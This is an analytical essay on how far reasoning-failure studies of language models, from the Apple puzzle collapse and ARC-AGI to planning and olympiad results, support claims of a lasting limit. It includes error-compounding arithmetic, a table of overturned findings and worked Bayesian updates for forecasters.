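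Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The task is long but simple. With four seats, one pair can take another pair over, come back and repeat, so every actor always stays with the right agent. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The model did worst with only five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the Apple team was right that a bigger boat changes the puzzle. Still, Gemini's success shows that a reasoning model could follow a simple plan for nearly 200 steps without a mistake.

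The failures at three pairs may be the best evidence of brittleness in the study. The Apple team guessed that River Crossing puzzles were rare on the web, so models had seldom encountered them. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find under the traditional names "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". Models did much better when the prompt used one of those names instead of actors and agents. They sometimes gave the right answer when their reasoning had never reached it, which looks like recall. Chan, a critic of the study, considered this the strongest argument in its favour.

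### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but there is little reason to doubt the result.

A model that writes a program to solve Tower of Hanoi may not be reasoning through the puzzle, because a recursive solution is a standard exercise in introductory computer science and the model can produce one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they barred tools. They compare a model that uses software to a student who asks to use it in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair defence of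 the experiment, but the experiment doesn't show what a model can do with a computer, and neither does MATH-Perturb, which also banned tools.

### What small errors do to long answers

A model that understands a puzzle perfectly and never gives up will still fail if the answer is long enough, because of the unreliability that Douglas and Bricken pointed to. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct a mistake, its chance of getting all T moves right is p^T. The table applies this formula to Tower of Hanoi at two illustrative levels of accuracy.

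| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost never | 4% |

With a constant 99.9% accuracy per move, a model's success rate on Tower of Hanoi falls from 77% to 2% when four discs are added. Steady, competent reasoning produces this abrupt collapse because the puzzle's length doubles with every disc. This undercuts a common reading of such curves, proposed by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, that genuine step-by-step reasoning should degrade gradually as puzzles grow and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Their own discussion of Tower of Hanoi includes the formula that implies this collapse.

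Compounding does not explain everything in the Apple results, however. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move should roughly square the success rate. DeepSeek-R1's results roughly fit this pattern. It solved 18% of eight-disc towers, which predicts about 3% at nine discs, and it solved none. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a little under 80% of seven-disc towers, which predicts around 60% at eight discs, or about 15 attempts out of 25, and it solved almost none. Either its error rate per move jumped on the longer puzzle or it approached the task differently.

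The Apple team tested one version of the compounding explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and critics had suggested that an unlucky choice becomes inevitable over thousands of tokens. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero removes the randomness, so the model always takes the most probable token. When the team did this with DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed on all four puzzles. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came slightly sooner, at eight discs instead of nine.

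This is good evidence that random sampling was not the cause, at least for that model. It doesn't show that the model lacked the method, because a model without randomness will still fail every time if its most probable choice is wrong at a single point in the solution.

### Why errors cluster

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the Apple results mostly show failures of execution, since the models begin with the right plan and follow it correctly for many moves. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then presented words one after another and had the models keep a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the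 best of the small and medium-sized models they tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. Some of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier part of the conversation to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong.

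They also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, those figures would imply an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. The two models would score almost the same on a short test, even though GPT-5 could do about 18 times as many additions as Gemini at the 80% threshold.

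The same arithmetic gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model that fails on long problems may therefore need only a small gain in per-step accuracy to succeed. However, the addition task is simpler than most real work, which has more ways to go wrong and more chances to notice and recover.

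Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors can also concentrate at particular points in a solution. (Abbé is affiliated with both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.) They returned to two of the Apple puzzles, supplied the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. On Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. That rate is far too high for a long solution without correction, but the errors were scattered, so taking the majority answer from several attempts at each step removes nearly all of them. Pushkin and Abbé credit Elliot Meyerson and colleagues with using a similar method to complete a million-step tower without an error.

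On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was a trivial one in copying out a long row of identical checkers, where o4-mini would drop one and GPT-5.2 would add one. Majority voting doesn't help on those steps, because most of the answers are wrong.

An average error rate can hide a step that a model always gets wrong. Suppose a model gets 254 steps of a 255-step solution right every time and the other step wrong every time. Its average accuracy is 99.6% per step. The simple formula, which treats errors as independent and multiplies this accuracy across all the steps, predicts a 37% chance of getting the whole solution right, but the true chance is zero.

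The hard steps mostly differed from model to model, so the puzzle itself did not make them hard. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model predict eight steps ahead and combining the overlapping predictions. With this help, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, each of which takes 323 moves. The Apple study had reported a collapse at 24 moves. The newer model, the supplied strategy and the extra software each account for part of this gain, which came within a year.

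### Do newer models still collapse?

Utsho and colleagues extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy still dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size, and writing more reasoning did not reliably help. Compounding errors alone would produce drops like these, so the size at which each model fails is more informative than the fact that it eventually fails.

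By July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had called the original findings "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Bubeck attributes them to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. That is plausible, given how easily training reduced the tendency to give up. But Bubeck works for the company that makes the models, and there appears to be no published rerun of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or anything later. A rerun would be cheap, and Bubeck says it would be interesting.

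The sceptics that Quanta Magazine interviewed still hold their interpretation. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning, thinks the Apple study showed that a model's training equips it to follow only a limited number of steps. Newer models can follow more, though the gains are uneven and the models probably haven't learned the underlying algorithms. If they haven't, they should still fail on long enough puzzles. But a person working by hand would too, so failure at some enormous length could not by itself confirm the theory. Kambhampati nonetheless calls these "wondrous times", referring to the famous open geometry problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026, so whatever the Apple puzzles measured did not prevent a later model from producing original mathematics.

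### Is reasoning all or nothing?

Suppose every objection so far failed, and no language model could ever write out a thousand moves without an error. Chan's main criticism is that even this would not show that models cannot reason. The Apple study's argument depends on reasoning being something a system either has or lacks, so that failing to execute a simple algorithm shows that everything else it does is memorisation. But people also rely on rules of thumb, as any mind with limited time must. They catch a ball without solving its equations of motion. Chan would probably not get through 1,023 Hanoi moves by hand either, and would write a script, as the models do when allowed. Chan thinks the useful question is how far a system's rules of thumb carry over to the problems one cares about.

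In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but he thinks human performance is the wrong standard. He argues that people invented computers because they are bad at long, tedious calculations, and that AGI should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability". People usually fail at such tasks because they lack memory, whereas a machine has gigabytes of it. Marcus would not trust a system that makes these mistakes with infrastructure, and he doubts that anyone can make AI safe without reliability. He also thinks that having models write code does not solve the problem, because they do not do that reliably either.

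A user who sees a model solve every four-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle may wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. This risk seems real, and it applies well beyond puzzles.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" should mean. If it means matching most people at most kinds of mental work, writing out 255 moves without an error is not a requirement, since most people would struggle to do it. If it means human flexibility plus the dependability of ordinary software, the Apple results count against the models of 2025, though a model that recognises when to hand the job to a program meets much of that standard. The experiments do not support Marcus's claim that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI are "truly remote". They show that several models from early 2025 could not dependably carry out long procedures unaided, and that some often did not try. Whether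 this weakness lasts depends on training and tools, which the experiments held fixed.

### What to check in a study like this

- Read some transcripts, especially from just past the point of collapse, to see whether the model attempted the problem. Find out which answers the researchers excluded too. The Apple team analysed only responses in the requested format, a rule that could discard an honest refusal and keep a made-up list of moves.
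- Run a solver on every problem. Six pairs of people and a boat can be on two riverbanks in only 8,192 combinations (2^13), so a laptop can establish in moments whether a solution exists. It is also worth comparing the instructions with the scoring. Lawsen noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than a valid one, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.
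- Multiply the length of the longest correct answer by the tokens that each step takes, then leave room for the reasoning. If the total is near the limit, failures at that size mean very little.
- Note whether the model had tools, and whether the conclusion is about the model alone or about the systems that people build with it.
- Look up when the developer released the model and how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. A study can come out months after its experiments, by which time a newer model may have replaced the one it tested.
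- Ask how people would do under the same conditions. The Apple study reports no human results on its puzzles. Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn Tower of Hanoi, but a child with a wooden set can see the discs and take back a bad move. A fairer comparison would give adults the written rules and ask them to type out all 255 moves, with one mistake counting as failure.

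## What became of earlier findings of failure?

Most of the best-known findings of failure no longer hold for the best models. One lasted five years and another four months. The systems that later succeeded usually had new training and used far more computation on each problem, and some also had tools. Sceptics reply that developers fix the famous examples and leave the underlying weakness alone, which was a reasonable reading of the record in 2022 but is much harder to defend now.

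The table lists ten findings by date. A finding counts as overturned if a later system scored more than 80% on the same test or a comparable one, regardless of what help the system had. For open findings, the fourth column gives the time from the finding to the release of the newest model in a retest.

| Test and date | Result and conclusion at the time | Later result | Years to overturn | What still fails |
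|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles (November 2019) | Under 20% until 2024; models can't adapt to new problems | o3, 87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3 Deep Think, 96% (early 2026) | 5.1 | About 4 puzzles in 100 |
| Everyday questions for GPT-2 (January 2020) | Superficial knowledge; learning from text alone has failed | GPT-3 fixed several (2020) | Open after 2.2 | Some questions, as of 2022 |
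| Everyday questions for GPT-3 (August 2020) | A poor grasp of reality | An updated GPT-3 got 4 of 6 old failures right (2022) | Open after 1.6 | Odd social situations, as of 2022 |
| Disguised Blocksworld (2023) | At most 4.3%; models can't plan | o1-preview, 52.8% (September 2024); Gemini 3 Flash, about 97% (December 2025) | 2.6 | Many much larger problems |
| School sums with tempting irrelevant remarks (October 2024) | Accuracy down by up to 65%; models copy reasoning steps | Llama 3.3, 78% (December 2024) | Open after 0.2 | The same remarks |
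| US olympiad proofs (March 2025) | Nearly all models under 5% | Gold-medal standard at the international olympiad (July 2025); original proofs (from May 2026) | 0.3 | The last problem of the 2025 international paper |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% in the first contest; a fundamental limitation | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (early 2026); contest winner, 91.25% (December 2026) | 0.9 | About 1 puzzle in 11 |
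| The Apple puzzles (June 2025) | Accuracy collapses as puzzles grow | GPT-5.2 with extra software, 80% on a 323-move puzzle | Open after 0.5 | Long solutions without help |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions (March 2026) | 0.51%; learning by exploring is unsolved | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% (September 2026) | 0.4 | Some games, in the standard setup |
| Misspelled words (2026) | GPT-5.4 loses 9 to 15 points | None yet | Open, no retest | The same misspellings |

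### Planning in disguise

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes the coloured blocks in eggsyntax's argument. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the blocks problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

Before September 2024, the best language models solved 57.6% of the ordinary block problems and at most 4.3% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% and 52.8%, according to results collected in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% over four PlanBench tasks, including the disguised blocks. Its scores varied by only about a point between tasks, so its score on the disguised blocks must be close to the average. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, and got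 a perfect score on three of the four tasks only when it was run within a system of agents.

PlanBench is now too easy to test the best models well, since its block problems have at most five blocks and 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, with as many as 477 blocks and some solutions over 1,000 steps long. They also made a copy of each problem with the names replaced by random strings. Of the 360 disguised problems, GPT-4.1 solved none without tools, GPT-5 solved 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, also without tools. The winner of a 2023 competition for planning programs, given half an hour per problem, solved 234.

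Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the names intact and only 14 fewer with them disguised. Recognising and remembering the original puzzle does not seem to explain its success. In its written reasoning, it identified the puzzle in four of the eight areas and never in the other four. If it had relied on recognition, it should have lost more in the areas where it recognised nothing, but it lost seven problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the areas where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 in the others.

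GPT-5 also produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, for moving passengers in lifts. That is nearly seven times as long as the solution to the eight-disc tower puzzle, which the models in the Apple study failed. But a long lift plan is easier to keep track of, because a lift can serve its passengers one after another.

Models still fail at some planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 of 45 disguised problems in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, even though Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, which is much easier to find than the shortest one. Disguising problems also still makes some models perform much worse. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms in Blocksworld a few at a time, and the share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40%.

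### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in November 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A single wrong cell counts as failure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

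The first system to pass relied on a large amount of expensive computation, but better training and engineering later made most of it unnecessary. By July 2026 a small Chinese model was scoring 89.0% for two cents a puzzle, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Version 2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. The best entry in that year's contest, which restricts entrants to modest hardware, scored 24%. Vahdati and colleagues noted that every type of system did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1, and inferred "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", or combining known rules in new ways. By then Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, but at more than $13 a puzzle, while no system on contest hardware had scored above 24%. They asked whether the field was closing the gap or masking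 it with scale.

That was a good argument because the next contest could test it. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and three other teams passed 85%. The original drop was already weak evidence of a fundamental limit. The designers had built version 2 to resist the methods that beat version 1, so they were aiming for a drop. People found version 2 harder too. The average person solved 77% of the public version 1 puzzles in one study and 60% of the version 2 puzzles in another.

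ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing the game for the first time, so a slow win gets partial credit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best frontier model scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

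Much of that failure came from the setup. The standard software lets a model carry notes from one move to the next, but not its full reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on a feature that condenses long conversations. The model also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

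Other teams built more elaborate software around existing models. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. They reached 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. This score is slightly inflated because, when the first model did badly on a game, they tried again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

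The foundation now publishes results for both setups. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the version that preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is more useful for forecasting what AI systems will do, because any developer can let a model keep a record of its own work.

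### Competition mathematics

The quickest reversal in the table was in mathematical proof. In March 2025, researchers in Zurich and Sofia published *Proof or Bluff?*, in which human judges graded models' full solutions to that year's US olympiad. Nearly every model scored below 5%, although the same models did well in contests that ask only for a final number. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language and used no tools. Marcus and his frequent co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, conceded that a successful scientist might keep such a medal on a CV for life.

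### What the passes relied on

The planning and olympiad results came from models working without tools, but in the ARC contests, tools, extra computation and new training all contributed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry. Several copies of an open-weight model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, another stage revised their answers, and one submission in each contest used a further-trained version of the model. The entry scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder credits the combination rather than any single part.

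Nearly all the passes since 2024 depend on one invention, the reasoning model, which ARC Prize (2025) ranks alongside the invention of the language model itself. The sceptics of early 2024 therefore look better than the table suggests. They doubted that larger versions of the same models would be enough, and the passes came instead from a new way of training the models and much more computation per answer. In eggsyntax's terms, language models may have been one significant breakthrough away from general reasoning in June 2024, and that breakthrough arrived in September. People who took "needs a breakthrough" to mean "far off" were wrong about the timing.

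*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* acknowledges that the extra computation complicates comparisons between old and new models. Eggsyntax did not think this mattered much for forecasting, since companies will readily pay for more computation on a problem worth solving, such as AI research.

### Why the table is not a fair sample

These ten findings became famous, and famous failures attract efforts to fix them. ARC came with large cash prizes, and 8,466 teams entered the 2026 contests. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a typical life cycle, in which a test becomes a marketing target and laboratories work on it until they reach the score they want. A failure that nobody has a reason to fix may last much longer.

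Vague claims are missing from a list of scored findings because nobody can score them. Critics once said that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That claim was precise enough to test, and it proved false. No test result could refute the claim that models have no real understanding, so the list will contain too large a share of claims that proved false.

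Recent findings have had little time to become outdated, and some old ones have not been properly retested. Researchers get little credit for showing that a failure reported in 2021 no longer occurs. This creates a bias in the opposite direction, making failures look more durable than they are.

The rows also aren't independent. Three of them are versions of ARC, and the same advance in training helped with most of the others.

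### Estimating a rate of overturning

Five of the ten findings no longer hold, but this 50% rate is misleading because it isn't tied to a period of time and counts a finding from this year as one that lasted. The five held for an average of 1.9 years, which underestimates how long findings last because it excludes those that still hold.

A better method counts the time during which each finding could have fallen and someone would have known. If findings fall at a constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is

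rate = number overturned / total years under test

The five findings that fell contribute 9.3 years of observation, and the five still open contribute 4.5 years, counted up to the newest model that anyone retested. The rate is 5 / 13.8, or about 0.36 a year. The chance that a finding falls within t years is 1 − e^(−0.36t), or 51% for two years. New findings don't distort the rate, because one that is two months old adds only two months to the denominator.

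The rate depends heavily on the cut-off date for open findings. Counting time up to December 2026 for all of them would roughly halve the rate, to 0.19 a year. It would also treat the GPT-3 questions as having survived more than six years of tests, when they were last retested in 2022.

With only five events, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.12 to 0.85 a year, which puts the two-year chance between 21% and 82%. That range doesn't allow for the biased sample. The rate also doesn't look constant, since it is 0.17 a year for findings made before 2024 and 1.3 a year for later ones. The increase is partly real acceleration and partly the result of prize money.

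This method also cannot identify a lasting barrier, because the formula assumes that every finding eventually stops holding. To estimate what share will hold permanently, one would need open findings that researchers had retested for years on the best available models, and the table has none.

### Patched examples and surviving categories

Marcus gave the classic reply in June 2022, after Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models could answer many of the questions that older ones had failed in Marcus and Davis's tests. A newer model correctly answered a question about where someone's clothes are if they left them at the dry cleaner's yesterday and have not collected them. Given another question, about a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean, fashionable bathing suit, the model still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

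Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that models had become more likely to get any given example right. But he and Davis had sorted their examples into categories, such as physical, biological and social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he saw no model that had mastered any of them. Other researchers kept finding the same kinds of error. Developers might also have added the published examples to the training data, and since they keep that data secret, no outsider could tell. He thought the models lacked "cognitive models of the world", so fixing examples would never be enough.

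Davis criticized Alexander for retrying only six questions, all of which the old GPT-3 had failed. The new version got four right, but a test like that cannot detect questions on which the model has got worse. It would also show improvement in an unchanged model whose answers varied from one attempt to the next. When Davis reran the full set, the gain was much smaller, and some answers had got worse.

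Alexander replied that none of this shows the improvement will stop. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and a rough guess for the human brain is a hundred trillion. GPT-3 reasoned badly at a thousandth of the brain's size, and GPT-2 reasoned worse at a hundredth of GPT-3's, but that is hardly evidence that no larger system could reason well. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a model of the world. Even so, Alexander was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough.

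Marcus's distinction between examples and categories is a good one, but he counted a category as broken for as long as anyone could find an error in it. It is more useful to measure the share of new questions in a category that a model gets right. By that standard, planning has improved as a category. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems and scrambled the names, so no developer could have patched them in advance, and the number solved still rose from zero to 231. The ARC contests also use puzzles that entrants have never seen.

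### Shortcuts and approximate retrieval

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries instead that models pass reasoning tests without using the kind of reasoning the tests were meant to measure. Her group tested models on a simpler relative of ARC and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often and relied more on superficial features. In a hypothetical puzzle about keeping the largest object, for example, a model might keep the colour that fills the most cells. That rule could fit every grid in the test but fail on new ones.

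High scores can therefore overstate what a model has understood. But Mitchell also told Quanta Magazine that the text a reasoning model writes is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside it, which would make the rules it states imperfect evidence too. Her group also found that when puzzles were presented as images, models often stated the right rule but failed to apply it, so those scores understated what the models had understood.

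Kambhampati theorizes that the models instead perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has absorbed a huge number of worked solutions, and the text it writes before answering makes it more likely to produce something that resembles them. That text needn't be an argument to help, just as muttering to yourself can jog your memory even if the words aren't an argument.

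Several experiments fit this account. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text without hurting its performance on a formal task. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could replace written reasoning. Another team estimated that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models' reasoning had little effect on their answers. The account would also explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark a model's attempts right or wrong during training.

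These findings are a good reason not to read a model's written reasoning as a record of its thoughts. They are weaker evidence about whether it reasons at all, since the network could do useful computation while it prints dots. They also imply that 40% to 70% of the written steps matter, if only 30% to 60% hardly do.

A model that relies on retrieval should also depend on familiar wording, and so far the best models depend on it less with each generation. Disguising the planning problems reduced DeepSeek-R1's successes by 41%, GPT-5's by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. Some dependence remains. When *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recast block problems as abstract puzzles about rewriting graphs, Gemini 3 Pro did less well, probably because it had never seen a puzzle like that. It still found plans close to the shortest possible, and it occasionally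 solved graph puzzles harder than their block equivalents.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot look up the answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI showed that the conjecture is false. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model used no proof-checking software.

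By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops runs along every link exactly twice. Faisal reports that by December, OpenAI had a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers.

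Neither patching nor contamination in the ordinary sense can explain these results. Approximate retrieval can explain them only if the term is broadened to include combining known techniques in new ways. That may be what the model did, but it is also a fair description of a lot of human mathematics. The label matters to a forecaster only if it implies a limit, and most people would have taken "retrieval" to imply a limit well short of the Riemann hypothesis.

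Some of the sceptics' concerns still stand. Only successful proofs make the news, so nobody outside the companies knows the success rate. A wrong attempt does little harm in mathematics, because an expert or a program can check it. Mitchell wants these systems to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them where checking is hard. A proof about points in a plane does not help settle whether people can. OpenAI published only a summary of the model's reasoning on the Erdős problem, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can verify the result but not how the model found it.

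In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, was scoring 7.78% on simple coloured games. Anyone who judged it by the games would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability, while the proof would have made such a low score surprising.

### Predictions and bets

Optimists have also made many wrong predictions. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster could also get bored of chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could not play draughts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

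Early agents are the nearest parallel to the failures in the table. In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT had a language model pursue a goal by prompting itself repeatedly. Enthusiasts expected these programs to do whole jobs, but they mostly got stuck in loops. A year later, the company Sakana said that its system was doing original AI research, a claim eggsyntax considered overblown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year. This came roughly true in software, where Quanta Magazine dates the transformation to the autumn of 2025, more than two years after the enthusiasts had expected it. It came true less clearly in other fields.

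Forecasters who expected progress have also sometimes been too cautious. In November 2024, eggsyntax had just raised every estimate, but gave a 20% chance that language models alone would reach 85% on ARC before systems that combined them with other software did. The next month, o3 scored 87.5%, although it far exceeded the contest's cost limits.

Public bets ought to settle some of this, but the two sides have made few with each other on clear questions. Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029, which Musk did not accept.

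In June 2022, Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated descriptions. To win, he needed a model that by June 2025 could get every detail right for at least three of five prompts, one of which was a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He declared victory after three months but took it back when readers objected to his marking. He declared victory again in July 2025, based on a newer OpenAI model, having won in about the time the bet allowed but much later than he first thought.

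One larger bet is still open. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing outstanding books and making major scientific discoveries.

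## How large an update does one result justify?

A routine failure on an altered test should raise the probability of a lasting barrier by a few percentage points. A failure under much stricter conditions could double it, though published results that meet all those conditions are hard to find. A lasting barrier is a limit that more training, scale and tools would not remove within the forecast period. Brittle results support longer timelines only if such a barrier exists, because a weakness that disappears next year would lengthen them very little.

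### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. In odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor

Bayes factor = P(result, given a lasting barrier) / P(result, given no lasting barrier)

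To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

A model's failure on a reasoning test is evidence of a deep limit only to the extent that models without one would have passed. If the failure was equally likely either way, the Bayes factor is 1 and the result should not change the forecast, however silly the mistake looks. People often consider only the numerator of the Bayes factor, which is the probability that a model with a deep limit would fail, and conclude that a model that failed probably has such a limit.

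Consider someone who starts by giving a lasting barrier a 30% chance. All the probabilities in these two cases are illustrative.

1. A routine result, such as a drop in accuracy on reworded problems, has a probability of 0.95 if there is a barrier and 0.7 if there isn't. The Bayes factor is 0.95 / 0.7, or 1.36. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%.
2. A demanding result has a probability of 0.8 with a barrier and 0.2 without one. The factor is 4, the odds rise to 1.71, and the probability is now 63%.

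Even if there is a barrier, the demanding result is less likely than the routine one, because special training or clever use of tools might help a limited model pass a particular test. The demanding result is still much better evidence of a barrier, because it would be so unusual without one.

| Probability of a barrier beforehand | After a routine failure | After a demanding failure |
|---|---|---|
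| 10% | 13% | 31% |
| 30% | 37% | 63% |
| 60% | 67% | 86% |

Someone who starts with a 10% probability that language models have a lasting barrier and then sees a demanding failure ends up about where the person in the example began. So two people can agree on what a study found and still disagree about how likely such a barrier is.

### Why a routine failure is weak evidence

The important number in the routine case is 0.7, the chance of seeing such a failure when there is no barrier. History suggests that this chance should be high, because each recent generation of models has failed some altered test: everyday questions for GPT-3, disguised block puzzles for the models of 2023, long towers of discs for the reasoning models of early 2025, and misspelled words for GPT-5.4. Several of the best-known failures disappeared within a few years, so a lasting barrier cannot have caused them. If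 models keep failing tests even without a barrier, another failure is roughly what we should expect.

People fail this kind of test too. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* cites the Wason task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a simple rule and do remarkably badly. Psychologists who study cognitive biases look for tasks that people will fail, much as AI researchers do with models, and they often test students who have little reason to think hard. Few would conclude from these results that humans can't reason.

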